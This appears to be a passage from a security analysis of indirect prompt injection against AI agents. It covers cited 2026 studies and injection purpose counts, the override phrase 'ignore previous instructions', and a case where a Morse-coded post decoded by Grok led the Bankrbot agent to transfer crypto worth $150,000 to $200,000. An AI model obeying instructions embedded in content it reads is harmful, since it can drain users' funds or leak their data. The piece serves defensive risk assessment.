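An attacker mostly has to beat defenses inside the model only once, because everyone uses the same model. Controls that depend on a particular user's contacts or payees make the attacker start again for each victim, although a plumber's hijacked mailbox would work against all his customers.

Frequent updates turn some of the attacker's one-time cost into a recurring one. If OpenAI or Google blocks a wording a week after it first appears, the attacker has only that week to recover the cost of developing it before having to develop another. Finding the next wording may cost less, though, because attackers keep what they have learned.

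### Injection attacks in 2026

Most injections found on the web so far are crude, and few aim at theft. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and found injections on about eight pages per million. They confirmed 15,387 injections in total, including some found through two services that scan internet servers.

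| Purpose (some injections have several) | Number |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by demanding nonsense output | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 |
| Replacing the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their search. When they tried injections on 13 models, the models complied at most 8% of the time, with the highest rate among smaller models reading plain text. Mitigations work best when attacks are this repetitive and rarely succeed. However, the search relied on known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so it would have missed an injection that reads like office mail. It also didn't cover email, the route used by the invoice scams that security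 firms reported in October 2026.

Google reached similar conclusions from its own scan in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results and a few unsophisticated attempts at theft, but the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects more and better attacks because agents are becoming more valuable targets and automation is making attacks cheaper. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way.

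Few prompt injection incidents have been recorded. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that security practitioners ranked prompt injection first in OWASP's list of risks for language model applications, though it wouldn't have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams' hard work to stop injections, which leaves fewer successful ones to reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count could also be low because attackers haven't tried much yet or because some victims never notice. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it, and 8,648 attacks met the requirements.

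OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack in which someone posted a message in Morse code on the social network X. The chatbot Grok decoded it, and Bankrbot, an agent that handles cryptocurrency, treated the result as a command and transferred tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker had first unlocked the wallet's transfer tools by sending it a digital collectible, and that about 80% of the money was later returned to Bankr.

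According to the security firm Zealynx, Bankr's founder confirmed that an earlier version of Bankrbot had blocked transfers triggered by Grok's replies, but that this guardrail was gone by launch. If ordinary code had enforced the rule on every transfer, the Morse message could not have triggered the transfer, whatever Grok wrote.

These figures are a poor basis for predicting losses. They mostly describe a period when building a good attack took skilled work, and the accounting example shows how quickly the targets worth attacking can change when less of that work is needed.

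### When a mitigation is enough

Making an attack unprofitable doesn't by itself protect the user, who can lose far more than the attacker gains. If the agent deletes a firm's files, for example, the attacker may earn nothing. The user's expected loss is the number of attempts times the success rate *p* times the damage from one success. With 20 malicious emails a year, a success rate of 0.1% and $400 lost per success, the expected loss is $8 a year, far less than the assistant's work is worth. If one success could empty a $200,000 account, the expected loss would be $4,000 a year. The firm also has to consider more than this average, because it would probably lose nothing but could lose the whole business.

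A mitigation is enough when these conditions hold together:

- The likely attackers want money, and the attack costs them more than it earns across all the victims they can reach.
- The user can bear or reverse the worst loss from a single success.
- Somebody will notice successful attacks and block them before attackers can reuse them widely.
- If one wording fools many copies of the assistant at once, the provider can cover the combined losses.

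Raising attacker cost is not enough against a spy or a vengeful former employee, because one person's mail may be worth almost any effort to them. It is also not enough when the harm can't be undone, as when a medical record is published. In such cases the defender needs a rule, enforced by ordinary code, that blocks the harm and still allows the task. If nobody can write such a rule, the defender has to withhold the capability from the agent.

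| Task | Sufficient protection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting newsletters into folders | Mitigation | The user can undo mistakes |
| Paying regular suppliers | A list of approved payees and a limit on amounts | Code can check both |
| Paying a new supplier | The user enters the account number after phoning the supplier | Nothing in the email can confirm the number |
| Rejecting job applicants | A person makes the decision | No rule can say which judgments are right |
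| Repairing software unattended | A container without production passwords | The agent has to act on error messages |

An enforced rule doesn't stop attacks that use only the actions it permits. Poireault reports OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel's warning that allow-lists have made some injection attacks easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already on the list. For the invoice assistant, a list of approved payees could still let an attacker take the money if it included a cryptocurrency exchange that uses the payment reference to determine which customer's account to credit.
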